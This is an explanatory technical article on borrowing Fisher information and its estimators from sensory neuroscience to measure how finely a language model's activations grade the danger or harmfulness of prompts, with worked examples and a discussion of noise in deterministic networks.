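# Using Fisher information to measure how finely AI models distinguish values of their internal variables

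## What does Fisher information say about telling nearby values apart?

Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of different observations depend on an unknown number, and therefore how precisely someone could estimate that number from the observations. Sensory neuroscientists use it to calculate how small a change in a stimulus, such as the tilt of a line, one could detect from the activity of a group of neurons. The internal activity of artificial neural networks, including language models, also changes with the input, so researchers can try the same calculation on them.

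In AI safety, the variables of interest include danger and harmfulness. Suppose one user asks a model about mixing two cleaning products in an open garage, and another asks about the same mixture in a small closed bathroom. Both situations are dangerous, and the second is somewhat worse. The model's internal activity may well mark both as dangerous, but most existing measurements don't show whether it also distinguishes how dangerous each one is.

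Those measurements use activations. A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, and the list at one layer and one position in the text is an activation. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of harmfulness across languages, ran each prompt through the model once and kept the activation at the prompt's last token from every layer. One of its two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers, each of which produces 3,584 numbers per token.

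A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 probes, each for a different kind of harm. A probe can pick up a variable that has no effect on the model's output. One way to check for an effect is steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and look at how its behaviour changes.

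Probes often do well at sorting clear cases. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate self-harm posts from other posts in four models. On one of its two datasets, the best probe for each model scored a random self-harm post above a random other post 92% to 97% of the time. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Both results concern a two-way split, so they don't show how finely the activations grade the cases on the harmful side.

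### Tuning curves, noise and d′

Neuroscientists worked out how to measure such gradations on a simpler variable, the tilt of a line. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) reviews the classic case, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) fire at a rate that depends on the edge's tilt. A neuron's tuning curve plots its average response against tilt. For these neurons, the curve is roughly bell-shaped, peaking at a preferred tilt and falling off on both sides.

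Detecting a small change depends more on the slope of that curve than on its height. The curve is flat at its peak, so a line one degree off the preferred tilt produces almost the same average response. On the flank, where the curve is steeper, a one-degree change alters the response noticeably. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to a tilt and still be nearly useless for distinguishing it from nearby tilts.

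The slope matters only relative to the noise, because the neuron's response varies even when the same line is shown again. Suppose one extra degree of tilt raises the average response by 2 spikes. If responses to a fixed tilt typically differ from their average by half a spike, the change is easy to detect. If they typically differ by ten spikes, the change is too small to detect from a single response. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

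With many neurons, the responses to each look at the line are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and repeated looks at the same tilt form a cloud of points. The noise covariance, Σ, describes the cloud's shape, meaning how much each neuron varies and how much neurons vary together. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the responses, so each cloud becomes a spread of single numbers. For a population, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two clouds along the readout, divided by the standard deviation of the noise along it, using the weights that make this ratio largest.

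Each of these terms has a counterpart in a language model:

| Tilt experiment | Language model |
|---|---|
| Tilt of the line, θ | Danger of the situation, on some numerical scale |
| Responses of N neurons | An activation of N numbers |
| Repeated looks at one tilt | Different prompts at one danger level |
| Tuning curve | Average of one activation coordinate at each danger level |
| Noise covariance | Spread of activations across prompts at one level |
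| Discrimination threshold in degrees | Smallest change in danger that a readout detects at a stated accuracy |

A neuron's response varies even when the stimulus stays the same, but a language model normally computes identical activations from identical text. For the third row, researchers therefore have to choose what counts as noise, and varying the wording is one of several options.

To turn d′ into an accuracy, suppose an observer sees one response and has to say which of two equally likely tilts produced it. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance at both tilts, the best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the two average readouts. The observer is wrong only when noise moves the readout more than d′/2 standard deviations towards the other average, so the accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 50% at d′ = 0, 69% at d′ = 1 and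 84% at d′ = 2. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* uses this set-up to relate Fisher information to the accuracy of a linear classifier.

### The definition, and the limit it sets on estimates

Fisher information generalises the comparison of slope with noise to any kind of response. Write p(r|θ) for the probability of response r when the variable has the value θ. Hold r fixed, let θ vary, and the logarithm of this expression is the log-likelihood. Its derivative shows how much that particular response favours a slightly larger θ over a slightly smaller one. Some responses favour larger values and others smaller ones, and under mild smoothness conditions the derivatives average out to zero. Squaring them first prevents the cancellation:

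J(θ) = E[ (∂ log p(r|θ) / ∂θ)² ]

where E denotes the average over responses at that θ. If a small change in θ barely alters the distribution of responses, the derivatives are close to zero and so is J.

For one neuron with Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², the derivative of the log-likelihood is (r − f)f′/σ², where r is the neuron's response, f is its tuning curve and f′ is the slope of that curve. The Fisher information J is the average square of this derivative. Since the average of (r − f)² is σ², J = f′²/σ², the squared slope over the noise variance. For a neuron whose spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean, J = f′²/f. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the fact that, for noise of a fixed shape with a given mean and variance, Gaussian noise gives the least Fisher information.

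The link to precision is the Cramér–Rao bound, which Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao each published in the 1940s. For any unbiased estimate θ̂ of the variable,

Var(θ̂) ≥ 1/J(θ).

An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true value. This condition is necessary because an estimator that always returns "30 degrees" has zero variance and would otherwise violate the bound. In some problems, no unbiased estimator reaches the bound.

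The result still limits how well real observers, who are often biased, can tell values apart. Suppose an observer exaggerates every difference in tilt by a factor of two. The gap between the average estimates for two tilts doubles, but so does the smallest possible spread of the estimates, so the ratio between them stays the same. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2018), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, rely on this when they bound discrimination thresholds by a constant over √J, regardless of bias.

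### Linear Fisher information and the threshold

J requires the full distribution of responses, which nobody has for thousands of neurons or activation coordinates. In practice researchers mostly compute linear Fisher information, which needs only averages and covariances:

I(θ) = f′(θ)ᵀ Σ(θ)⁻¹ f′(θ)

Here f′ is the column of tuning-curve slopes, one per neuron. The superscript T turns that column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. According to Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, I is the inverse variance of the best unbiased linear estimate near θ, and a lower bound on the full Fisher information. They also show that estimates of I from limited data are biased unless corrected.

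The formula follows from asking which readout is best. Take any set of weights w. When the variable moves by a small amount Δθ, the readout's average moves by wᵀf′Δθ, while its noise has variance wᵀΣw. The squared ratio of movement to noise is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, and its value there is Δθ² · f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′. That squared ratio is d′², so

d′ ≈ Δθ √I.

The approximation requires tuning curves to be nearly straight between the two values and noise to be about the same at both. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) makes both assumptions, and also assumes Gaussian variability, when it applies the measure to monkeys that discriminate orientations. Converting I into percent correct requires the Gaussian assumption, but *Understanding multivariate brain activity* makes clear that I itself does not depend on it.

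To get the discrimination threshold, fix the d′ that counts as "detected" and solve for Δθ:

Δθ = d′/√I

A stricter accuracy criterion raises every threshold by the same factor, so thresholds remain proportional to 1/√I. Halving a threshold therefore requires four times the information. *Discriminating Natural Image Statistics from Neuronal Population Codes* derives the same 1/√I rule for a task with two stimuli per trial.

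The criterion matters when comparing published thresholds. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded hundreds of V1 neurons at a time in mice watching drifting stripes. For one session, they calculated a threshold of about 15.2° for the direction of drift, at 80% correct. This assumes an observer who receives two responses, one from each direction, and has to match each response to its direction, which is easier than judging a single response. With a single response, the threshold for the same neurons would be about 21.5°, which is √2 times as large. Behavioural studies of mice have reported thresholds from 6.6° up to 30° or 40°, but they used different stimuli, so the comparison establishes little beyond the order of magnitude.

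Kafashan and colleagues also extended the measure to values that lie far apart. They computed (d′/δθ)² for directions δθ = 45° apart, a quantity that becomes ordinary linear Fisher information as δθ shrinks. This is convenient for a variable like danger, because prompts come in steps and nobody can write one that is exactly 0.01 units more dangerous. The measure still requires a known δθ, which a two-way probe leaves undetermined. If the self-harm probes' scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, success rates of 92% to 97% at ranking one post of each kind would correspond to a d′ of roughly 2.0 to 2.7. But the two classes have no stated distance between them on a scale of severity, so we can't calculate a threshold.

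### Two neurons, worked through

For example, two neurons might respond to a line near some reference tilt. For each extra degree of tilt, neuron A's average response rises by 2 and neuron B's by 1. The noise variance is 4 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B.

If the noise in A is independent of the noise in B, Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to a sum over neurons:

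I = 2²/4 + 1²/1 = 2

Neuron A has twice the slope of B but also twice the standard deviation, so each contributes 1 to the Fisher information. The threshold at d′ = 1 is 1/√2, or 0.71 degrees. An observer who gets one response from each neuron and has to choose between two tilts 0.71 degrees apart is right 69% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, the observer needs d′ = 1.68, which takes a difference of 1.19 degrees.

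Now let the noise have a correlation of 0.5, so that when A fires more than its average, B tends to as well. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and the matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [4 1; 1 1],  Σ⁻¹ = ⅓ [1 −1; −1 4]

with semicolons separating the rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by the slopes (2, 1) gives (⅓, ⅔), and multiplying again by the slopes gives I = ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3. The threshold at d′ = 1 rises to 0.87 degrees, although neither neuron has become noisier or less sensitive by itself.

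Whether the noise is independent or correlated, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the readout is A's response plus twice B's, and it rises by 4 for each degree of tilt. With independent noise, its variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so the Fisher information is 4²/8 = 2. With correlated noise, the shared fluctuations add another 4 to the variance, so the Fisher information is 4²/12 = 4/3. It is lower because a shared upward fluctuation looks just like a small increase in tilt, and averaging the two neurons' responses does not remove it.

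If the correlation is −0.5 instead, the fluctuations partly cancel, so I rises to 4 and the threshold drops to half a degree. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, prove more generally that if every pair of neurons has noise correlations opposite in sign to the similarity of their slopes, linear Fisher information exceeds what independent noise would give. The converse holds only for weak correlations. Strong correlations with the same sign as the slope similarity can also increase the information, because a readout can subtract one neuron's noise from another's.

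Even a neuron with no tuning can add information. If B's slope is zero and the correlation stays at 0.5, neuron A alone gives I = 1 and the pair gives 4/3, because B's response partly reveals how far noise has shifted A's. For the same reason, discarding activation coordinates whose averages do not change with danger may discard information about danger. Whether correlations raise or lower the information in a real population has to be measured. When Kafashan and colleagues removed the correlations from the mouse recordings by shuffling trials separately for each neuron, the information rose in every dataset.

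All these figures depend on measuring tilt in degrees. If tilt is measured in half-degrees instead, both slopes halve, I falls from 2 to 0.5, and the threshold becomes 1.41 half-degrees, which is the same tilt as before. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the general rule that √J multiplied by a small step stays the same under any smooth relabelling of the variable. Unlike tilt, danger has no natural unit, and stretching the upper half of a danger scale lowers the Fisher information there without any change in the model. Relabelling doesn't change how far apart two particular cases are in d′, but it can change whether a model appears "less sensitive at the top of the scale".

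When several variables change together, Fisher information becomes a matrix J, and d′² = Δsᵀ J Δs for a small joint change Δs. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (Menke, 2026) uses this form to model which colour differences people can just detect, across 96 measured conditions. The model's 17 parameters were fitted to those same data, so its success is better evidence that the approach is flexible than that it can predict new results. The matrix form would also suit an AI model in which, say, the severity and likelihood of a harm vary together.

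### What a linear readout misses

Linear Fisher information captures only what shows up in the average responses. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of what it leaves out. A model neuron responds to edges of a certain tilt, positively if the edge runs from dark to light and negatively if it runs from light to dark. When both kinds of edge are equally common, the responses average to zero at every tilt, so the tuning curve is flat and I = 0. But the responses are far from zero when the edge is near that tilt and close to zero otherwise, so their variance depends on the tilt, and squaring them recovers information about the tilt.

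For Gaussian responses there is an exact expression for the missing part:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′ + ½ tr[ (Σ⁻¹ Σ′)² ]

where Σ′ is the rate at which the covariance changes with θ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is linear Fisher information. The second is zero only when the noise is the same at every value.

Information about a variable can also be in combinations of responses. Yang and colleagues describe two on-off neurons and a variable that has one value when the neurons' states match and another when they differ. Neither neuron alone is informative about the variable, and neither is any weighted sum of the two, but the product of their responses gives it exactly.

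Similarly, an activation coordinate in a language model could go up with danger in questions about chemicals and down with danger in questions about medicines, so that its average over both topics would not change with danger. A linear analysis that pooled the topics would find no information about danger in this coordinate, whereas an analysis of either topic alone would find plenty. So a low value of I has at least two possible explanations. The activations may not separate the values, or they may separate them in a form that no single weighted sum can extract.

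The restriction to linear readouts is a real limitation, but it has an advantage, because linear Fisher information measures what a later stage can use without further nonlinear processing. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of faces. V1 neurons carry information about faces, but extracting it takes elaborate computation, so we would expect linear information about faces to be low in V1 and greater in higher visual areas. Similarly, values that a linear readout can barely tell apart at an early layer of a language model may be easy to distinguish at a later one, so measuring a single layer could be misleading.

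### Fisher information over a network's weights

In machine learning, "Fisher information" usually refers to a matrix defined over a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than over its internal variables. The matrix has a row and a column for each weight, of which a large language model has billions, and it measures how strongly the network's output probabilities change when the weights change slightly. Researchers use approximations of it to choose better training steps, or to decide which weights to protect when a network learns a new task.

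Fisher information about danger and Fisher information about a model's weights have the same definition, except that the derivative of the log-likelihood is taken with respect to a different quantity. We measure the first by keeping the weights fixed, varying how dangerous the described situation is, and looking at the activations. For the matrix over the weights, we keep the inputs fixed and differentiate with respect to the weights. A large entry in that matrix means that the output depends heavily on some weight, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model's activations separate the open garage from the closed bathroom.

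## How is Fisher information estimated from recordings, and when does it mislead?

Computing linear Fisher information exactly requires the true slopes of the tuning curves, f′, and the true noise covariance, Σ, but researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of recorded responses. In the usual experiment, they show two nearby stimuli, a distance dθ apart, T times each, and record N neurons. They estimate the slopes by dividing the difference between the two average responses by dθ, and they estimate the covariance from the scatter around those averages. Putting both estimates directly into f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ gives a result that is too high on average, and with few trials it can be far too high.

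### Two biases in opposite directions

Part of the excess comes from squaring the difference between a neuron's average responses to the two stimuli. Even if the true averages are equal, the measured ones differ a little by chance, and after squaring, chance differences in either direction count as information. The rest comes from inverting the covariance matrix. In a small sample, some weighted sums of the responses happen to vary very little, and the inverse weights them as if they were almost free of noise.

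For Gaussian responses, Kanitscheider and colleagues calculated how large the error is on average. Expressed as d′², which is I multiplied by dθ², the plug-in estimate averages

(2T−2)/(2T−N−3) × (d′² + 2N/T).

If the responses of 50 neurons don't depend on the stimulus, the true d′ is zero. But with 50 recorded trials of each stimulus, the estimate of d′² averages about 4.2. That corresponds to a d′ of just over 2, or about 85% correct discrimination from responses that carry no information about the stimulus.

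The traditional alternative is a cross-validated decoder. Researchers fit a linear readout to some of the trials and measure its performance on the others. Chance patterns in the first set don't recur in the second, so fitting them doesn't inflate the measured performance. But they do distort the readout's weights, so it performs worse than the best possible readout and the estimate comes out too low. In simulations with 50 neurons, the decoder needed about 1,250 trials per stimulus, or 25 per neuron, to recover 90% of the true information. A probe's accuracy on held-out prompts is an estimate of this kind.

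### The corrected estimator

Because the average error of the plug-in estimate is known, it can be undone. The bias-corrected estimator is

Î = μ′ᵀ S⁻¹ μ′ × (2T−N−3)/(2T−2) − 2N/(T dθ²)

where μ′ is the measured difference in average responses divided by dθ, and S is the average of the two sample covariance matrices. The multiplication reverses the inflation caused by inverting S, and the subtraction removes the squared chance differences. Here dθ is the whole distance between the two stimuli. The original paper's text defined it as half that distance, a slip that the published *Correction* (2016) fixed. Anyone who follows the old definition gets four times too much information.

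The derivation assumes Gaussian variability, the same covariance at both stimuli, and tuning curves that are nearly straight between them. It also requires T to be above (N+2)/2, since otherwise S has no inverse, and the variance of the estimate becomes infinite as T falls to (N+5)/2. Keeping the variance finite takes at least 28 trials per stimulus for 50 neurons, and would take about 1,800 prompts at each level of danger for a language-model layer with 3,584 coordinates. Even above these minimums, the decoder may be more accurate than this estimator when T is below N.

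Kanitscheider and colleagues tested the estimator on 50 simulated neurons that responded to noisy images of oriented stripes. With 250 trials per stimulus, its typical error was 11% of the true information, compared with 24% for the decoder. The decoder needed 1,000 trials per stimulus to do as well. The simulated neurons fired with Poisson noise, so the correction can work even when its assumption of Gaussian noise doesn't hold exactly.

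The correction also worked on recordings from 52 sites in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, which saw two gratings 900 times each. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 100 trials. The decoder's upper bound, from training trials, and its lower bound, from held-out trials, were still 18% apart after all 900. But when the researchers counted spikes over only 50 milliseconds, nearly a fifth of the trials contained no spikes from any neuron, and corrected estimates from small numbers of trials were biased again.

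An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, especially when the two stimuli are close together (small dθ). With 50 neurons and 250 trials, the paper's variance formula gives a standard error of 51% of the true value when the stimuli are d′ = 0.5 apart, 22% at d′ = 1 and 12% at d′ = 2. The estimate can even be negative. A larger dθ makes the estimate more precise, but if the tuning curves bend between the two stimuli, the difference in average responses no longer gives the local slope.

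### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Small errors in the covariance matter so much because a very small part of the covariance can limit the information in a large population. Suppose that noise in the eye makes the tilt of a line appear to change slightly from one look to the next. The responses of all the neurons further along then shift together, exactly as they would if the line's tilt had changed. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, describe this as noise that mimics the response to a stimulus change that did not occur. Such noise is likely in the cortex because, as *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out, cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal.

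If the wobble has variance ε, it adds ε f′f′ᵀ to the noise covariance. Call the rest of the covariance Σ₀, and the information there would be without the wobble I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′. To find the new information, multiply the full covariance by Σ₀⁻¹f′:

(Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ) Σ₀⁻¹f′ = f′ + ε f′ I₀ = (1 + εI₀) f′

Dividing by 1 + εI₀ shows that Σ⁻¹f′ equals Σ₀⁻¹f′/(1 + εI₀). Multiplying by f′ᵀ then gives

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀), or equivalently 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε.

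The variance of the best unbiased linear estimate is 1/I, and the wobble adds its own variance, ε, to it. Adding neurons can increase I₀, the information without the wobble, indefinitely, but I never exceeds 1/ε.

No choice of weights removes the variance caused by the wobble. An unbiased readout must rise by one degree when the tilt does, so wᵀf′ = 1. The wobble therefore adds ε(wᵀf′)² = ε to the readout's variance, whatever the weights. Weights that cancelled the wobble would also cancel the readout's response to tilt. With a wobble of one degree (ε = 1), a population with I₀ = 2 has I = 0.67, and one with I₀ = 100 has I = 0.99. The threshold at d′ = 1 falls only from 1.22 degrees to 1.005, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below one degree.

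Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, named these "differential correlations" and argued that only they limit information in large populations. They also warned that differential correlations are probably very small and masked by correlations that do not limit information, so looking for them directly in a measured covariance matrix is unlikely to work. Smith and Parker found indirect evidence that differential correlations matter for behaviour. In two monkeys that had to detect a change in depth, the strength of apparently information-limiting correlations just before the change was associated with how accurately they responded.

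### Hundreds of mouse neurons at once

Even if the limit can't be seen in the covariance matrix, it may show in how information grows with the number of neurons. To look for it there, Kafashan and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 V1 neurons at a time in four mice, over 16 sessions. The mice passively watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions, 45° apart, for half a second per trial. On average, about a third of the neurons had no appreciable tuning to the stripes, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because untuned neurons can help a readout subtract noise.

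One study applied the bias-corrected estimator to populations of increasing size, adding the recorded neurons in many random orders. Each extra neuron added less information than the one before. When the trials were shuffled to remove correlations between neurons, information grew linearly with the number of neurons, so the correlations caused the diminishing returns.

To extrapolate, Kafashan and colleagues assumed that without differential correlations each neuron would add the same amount c on average. Putting I₀ = cN and ε = 1/I∞ into the formula above gives their saturation curve:

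I_N = 1 / ( 1/(cN) + 1/I∞ )

Here I∞ is the information in an infinitely large population of the same kind. To check the curve by eye, one can plot 1/I_N against 1/N, which should give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. If information grew without limit, the line would meet the axis at zero. The measured points were very close to straight lines (average adjusted R² about 0.999), and all the lines met the axis significantly above zero.

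The 15.2° threshold given earlier describes only the neurons recorded in one session. Estimating how many neurons carry nearly all the information requires extrapolating the fitted curve well beyond the data. Setting I_N to 95% of I∞ gives N = 19 I∞/c, 19 times the number needed for half the information. This estimate was in the tens of thousands for every mouse, with 48,000 as a cautious figure. Mouse V1 has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, so by this estimate its code is highly redundant.

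The neurons that are most informative about one pair of directions can be much less informative about another. For a single pair, the best 30% of the recorded neurons held 90% of the information, but the same neurons held only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. Keeping only the directions in activity space that vary most also lost information. Those that held 90% of the noise variance held only 59% of the information, since a small signal can still be easy to detect where there is little noise. Reducing the data to a few principal components before measuring anything, a common way of coping with too few trials, can therefore discard much of the information.

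### Does the information really level off?

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) dispute the ceiling in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They point out that a good fit of I₀/(1 + εI₀) can't establish a limit, because I₀ could be any growing function and ε is unknown. They reanalysed recordings from five mice shown gratings tilted between 43° and 47°, with 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons recorded in each mouse.

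Their method splits the noise into perpendicular directions, each with its own variance λᵢ, and writes the information as a sum over them:

I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the signal f′ and noise direction i. As the population grows, |f′|² grows in proportion to N. In the noisiest directions the variance grows just as fast, so what each of them contributes levels off. The quieter directions can go on adding information unless the share of the signal that lies in them shrinks quickly enough. In all five mice it shrank too slowly. For one mouse, the fitted growth was roughly N to the power 0.52, which means that doubling the number of neurons raises the information by 43% and lowers the threshold by 16%, with no end to the improvement.

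Moosavi and colleagues also tested another group's method, which first reduces the data to fewer dimensions, on simulated populations whose information had no limit. The estimated information saturated anyway, which is good evidence that an apparent ceiling can come from the analysis. But Moosavi and colleagues' own conclusion also relies on extrapolation. For the mouse just mentioned, they used subpopulations of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons to estimate how the signal aligns with the noise, and assumed that the pattern continues in larger populations. Their theory also leaves out the fact that information in a real brain can't exceed what the retina supplies.

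Both groups find that correlations make the information in V1 neurons partly redundant, so the claim that each added neuron contributes less information seems well supported. The figure of tens of thousands of neurons is much less certain because it depends on the disputed curve. The disagreement does not undermine the theory of differential correlations. Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information rises towards a ceiling as we sample more neurons from a fixed population, the noise covariance must contain a component of the form ε f′f′ᵀ.

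### Weak signals and distant confusions

Even a perfectly estimated Fisher information can mislead, because it describes only what happens very close to one value of the variable. It predicts an observer's errors well if the observer's estimates cluster tightly around the true value. When signals are weak, the response to one tilt can by chance look like a typical response to a very different tilt, and we can't tell how often that happens from the slopes at the true tilt.

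Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002) showed in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding* that Fisher information is a valid measure of precision only if the difference between a neuron's lowest and highest expected spike counts in the time available is large enough. They found that the best width for a bell-shaped tuning curve depends on how long the observer has to read the response.

In *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited*, Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2011) simulated 100 neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves and compared Fisher information with the errors of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the responses. Fisher information favoured narrow tuning curves whether the observer had 10 milliseconds or a full second, but the ideal observer did better with broad curves when time was short.

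This happens because the tuning-curve width that gives the most Fisher information shrinks as the population grows, so that only about three neurons respond to any one tilt. Very similar tilts activate overlapping groups of neurons, whose steep tuning curves separate them well. But when two tilts are very different, they activate separate groups, and telling them apart requires detecting which group is active against the background firing of all the other neurons. In 10 milliseconds that often fails, and adding neurons doesn't help, because each group still has only about three. The problem fades with more time, but *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* reports that, for neurons with independent Poisson noise, codes with higher Fisher information tend to need longer before the large errors disappear.

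### Why it is not mutual information

Fisher information is easily confused with mutual information because of its name. Mutual information is a single number, usually in bits, that measures how much an observer learns about the stimulus from the response, averaged over all possible stimuli according to how common each one is. Fisher information has a separate value at every point on the stimulus scale and doesn't depend on how common the stimuli are. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* explains that researchers often use Fisher information to approximate mutual information because computing mutual information requires integrating over every possible stimulus and response.

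Two neurons can have the same Fisher information but convey different amounts of information about a stimulus. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, compare a tuning curve that keeps rising with an equally steep one that rises and then falls. In a simple version, neuron A's average response rises by 1 for each degree of tilt from −10° to 10°. Neuron B's rises by 1 per degree up to 0° and then falls at the same rate. With the same Gaussian noise, Fisher information is identical for both neurons everywhere except at B's peak, where the slope is undefined. But B's average response is the same at −5° and 5°, so it doesn't show which way the line leans. If the noise is low and all tilts are equally common, B conveys about one bit less than A because of this ambiguity.

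### Larger steps and the multi-scale version

One remedy is to compare values that are further apart, using (d′/δθ)² with the average of the two covariance matrices. The same bias correction applies. For neuron B, this measure is zero for the pair −5° and 5°, which reveals the confusion that Fisher information does not detect.

The estimate applies to the pair of values compared, so it can change with the size of the step between them. In the macaque recordings of Kanitscheider and colleagues, the estimates correspond to 77% correct for gratings 7° apart and 92% for 21°. If the tuning curves had been straight and the noise constant, d′ would have tripled, but it rose by a factor of only about 1.9. The information per squared degree was therefore roughly 40% as large over the wider step. This makes a measurement over a large step a poor guide to the fine threshold, and two studies that use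 different steps can get different estimates for the same neurons.

Azeglio and colleagues combine all the step sizes in one measure. They blur the stimulus by adding Gaussian noise of variance t, and compute the Fisher information J_t that the response carries about the blurred value. At t = 0 this is ordinary Fisher information. As t grows, fine distinctions are lost and only coarse ones still count. The multi-scale Fisher information adds up the contributions from every amount of blur:

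G(x) = ∫₀^∞ (φ_t ∗ J_t)(x) dt

where φ_t ∗ means averaging over nearby values with a Gaussian of variance t. The average of G over all stimuli is exactly twice the mutual information, measured in natural units (one of which is about 1.44 bits). For a stimulus with several dimensions, G is a matrix, and the sum of its diagonal takes its place.

Fisher information and mutual information behave differently, as an example that can be solved by hand shows. Let the stimulus follow a normal distribution with variance s², and let a neuron's response equal the stimulus plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Fisher information is 1/σ² everywhere, and the integral is G = ln(1 + s²/σ²), exactly twice the mutual information. If σ² falls from s²/100 to s²/200, Fisher information doubles, but mutual information rises only from 3.33 to 3.83 bits.

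For high-dimensional stimuli the integral has no such solution, so Azeglio and colleagues estimate G with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to recover a stimulus from a blurred version of it. They applied the method to 50 neurons from each of two visual areas in macaques that viewed natural images. The method requires extra assumptions, because G depends on how common each stimulus is and on a scale along which a given amount of blur means the same thing everywhere. Danger has no natural unit, so researchers would have to choose such a scale, as well as the distribution of cases, before computing G.

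## What counts as noise in a network that computes deterministically?

The estimators described above rely on responses that vary when a stimulus is repeated, but a language model that reads the same prompt twice computes the same activation twice, apart from tiny numerical errors. Without variation, the covariance matrix Σ is zero and has no inverse, so the formula I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ is undefined. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to every coordinate, the information is |f′|²/σ², which grows without limit as σ² approaches zero, since an observer who faces no noise can detect any difference, however small.

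Research on mutual information in neural networks ran into the same difficulty. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations. If the activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is therefore infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset, it is a constant that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Earlier studies had reported that mutual information falls during training, but they had sorted each unit's output into bins before calculating it, and the falls came from the coarseness of the bins. With 4,096 inputs and small enough bins, the estimate stayed at its maximum possible value, ln 4096 ≈ 8.3.

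### Different prompts almost surely give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard text-generating transformer gives different last-token activations to any two different prompts, with probability one over its random initial weights. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth components and training by a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

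The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of giving the two prompts identical activations. Training doesn't make them identical either, because a training step can't squash a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

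Nikolaou and colleagues also tested about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two last-token activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small at a single layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matched. The result applies to real text, not to arbitrary numerical inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many of a transformer's components individually map different inputs to the same output.

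The activations therefore differ between the open garage and the closed bathroom, but they also differ between two versions of the bathroom question that are identical except for a comma. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. That is true, but the prompt also contains all the information needed to judge the danger, and someone reading it would still have to make that judgment. Researchers need to ask whether a difference in danger is large compared with some other variation, and they have to choose which variation to use.

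### Equal noise on every coordinate

The simplest choice is to assume Gaussian noise that has the same variance on every coordinate and is independent between coordinates. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, did this to predict which changes to a photograph people would notice. If the variance is 1, Σ disappears from the formula and I = f′ᵀf′, the squared length of the shift in activations. An image has many pixels that can change, so the slopes form a matrix with one column per pixel. The usual name for this matrix of derivatives is J, for Jacobian, and the Fisher information matrix is then JᵀJ. (This J is not the Fisher information J(θ) of the earlier formulas.)

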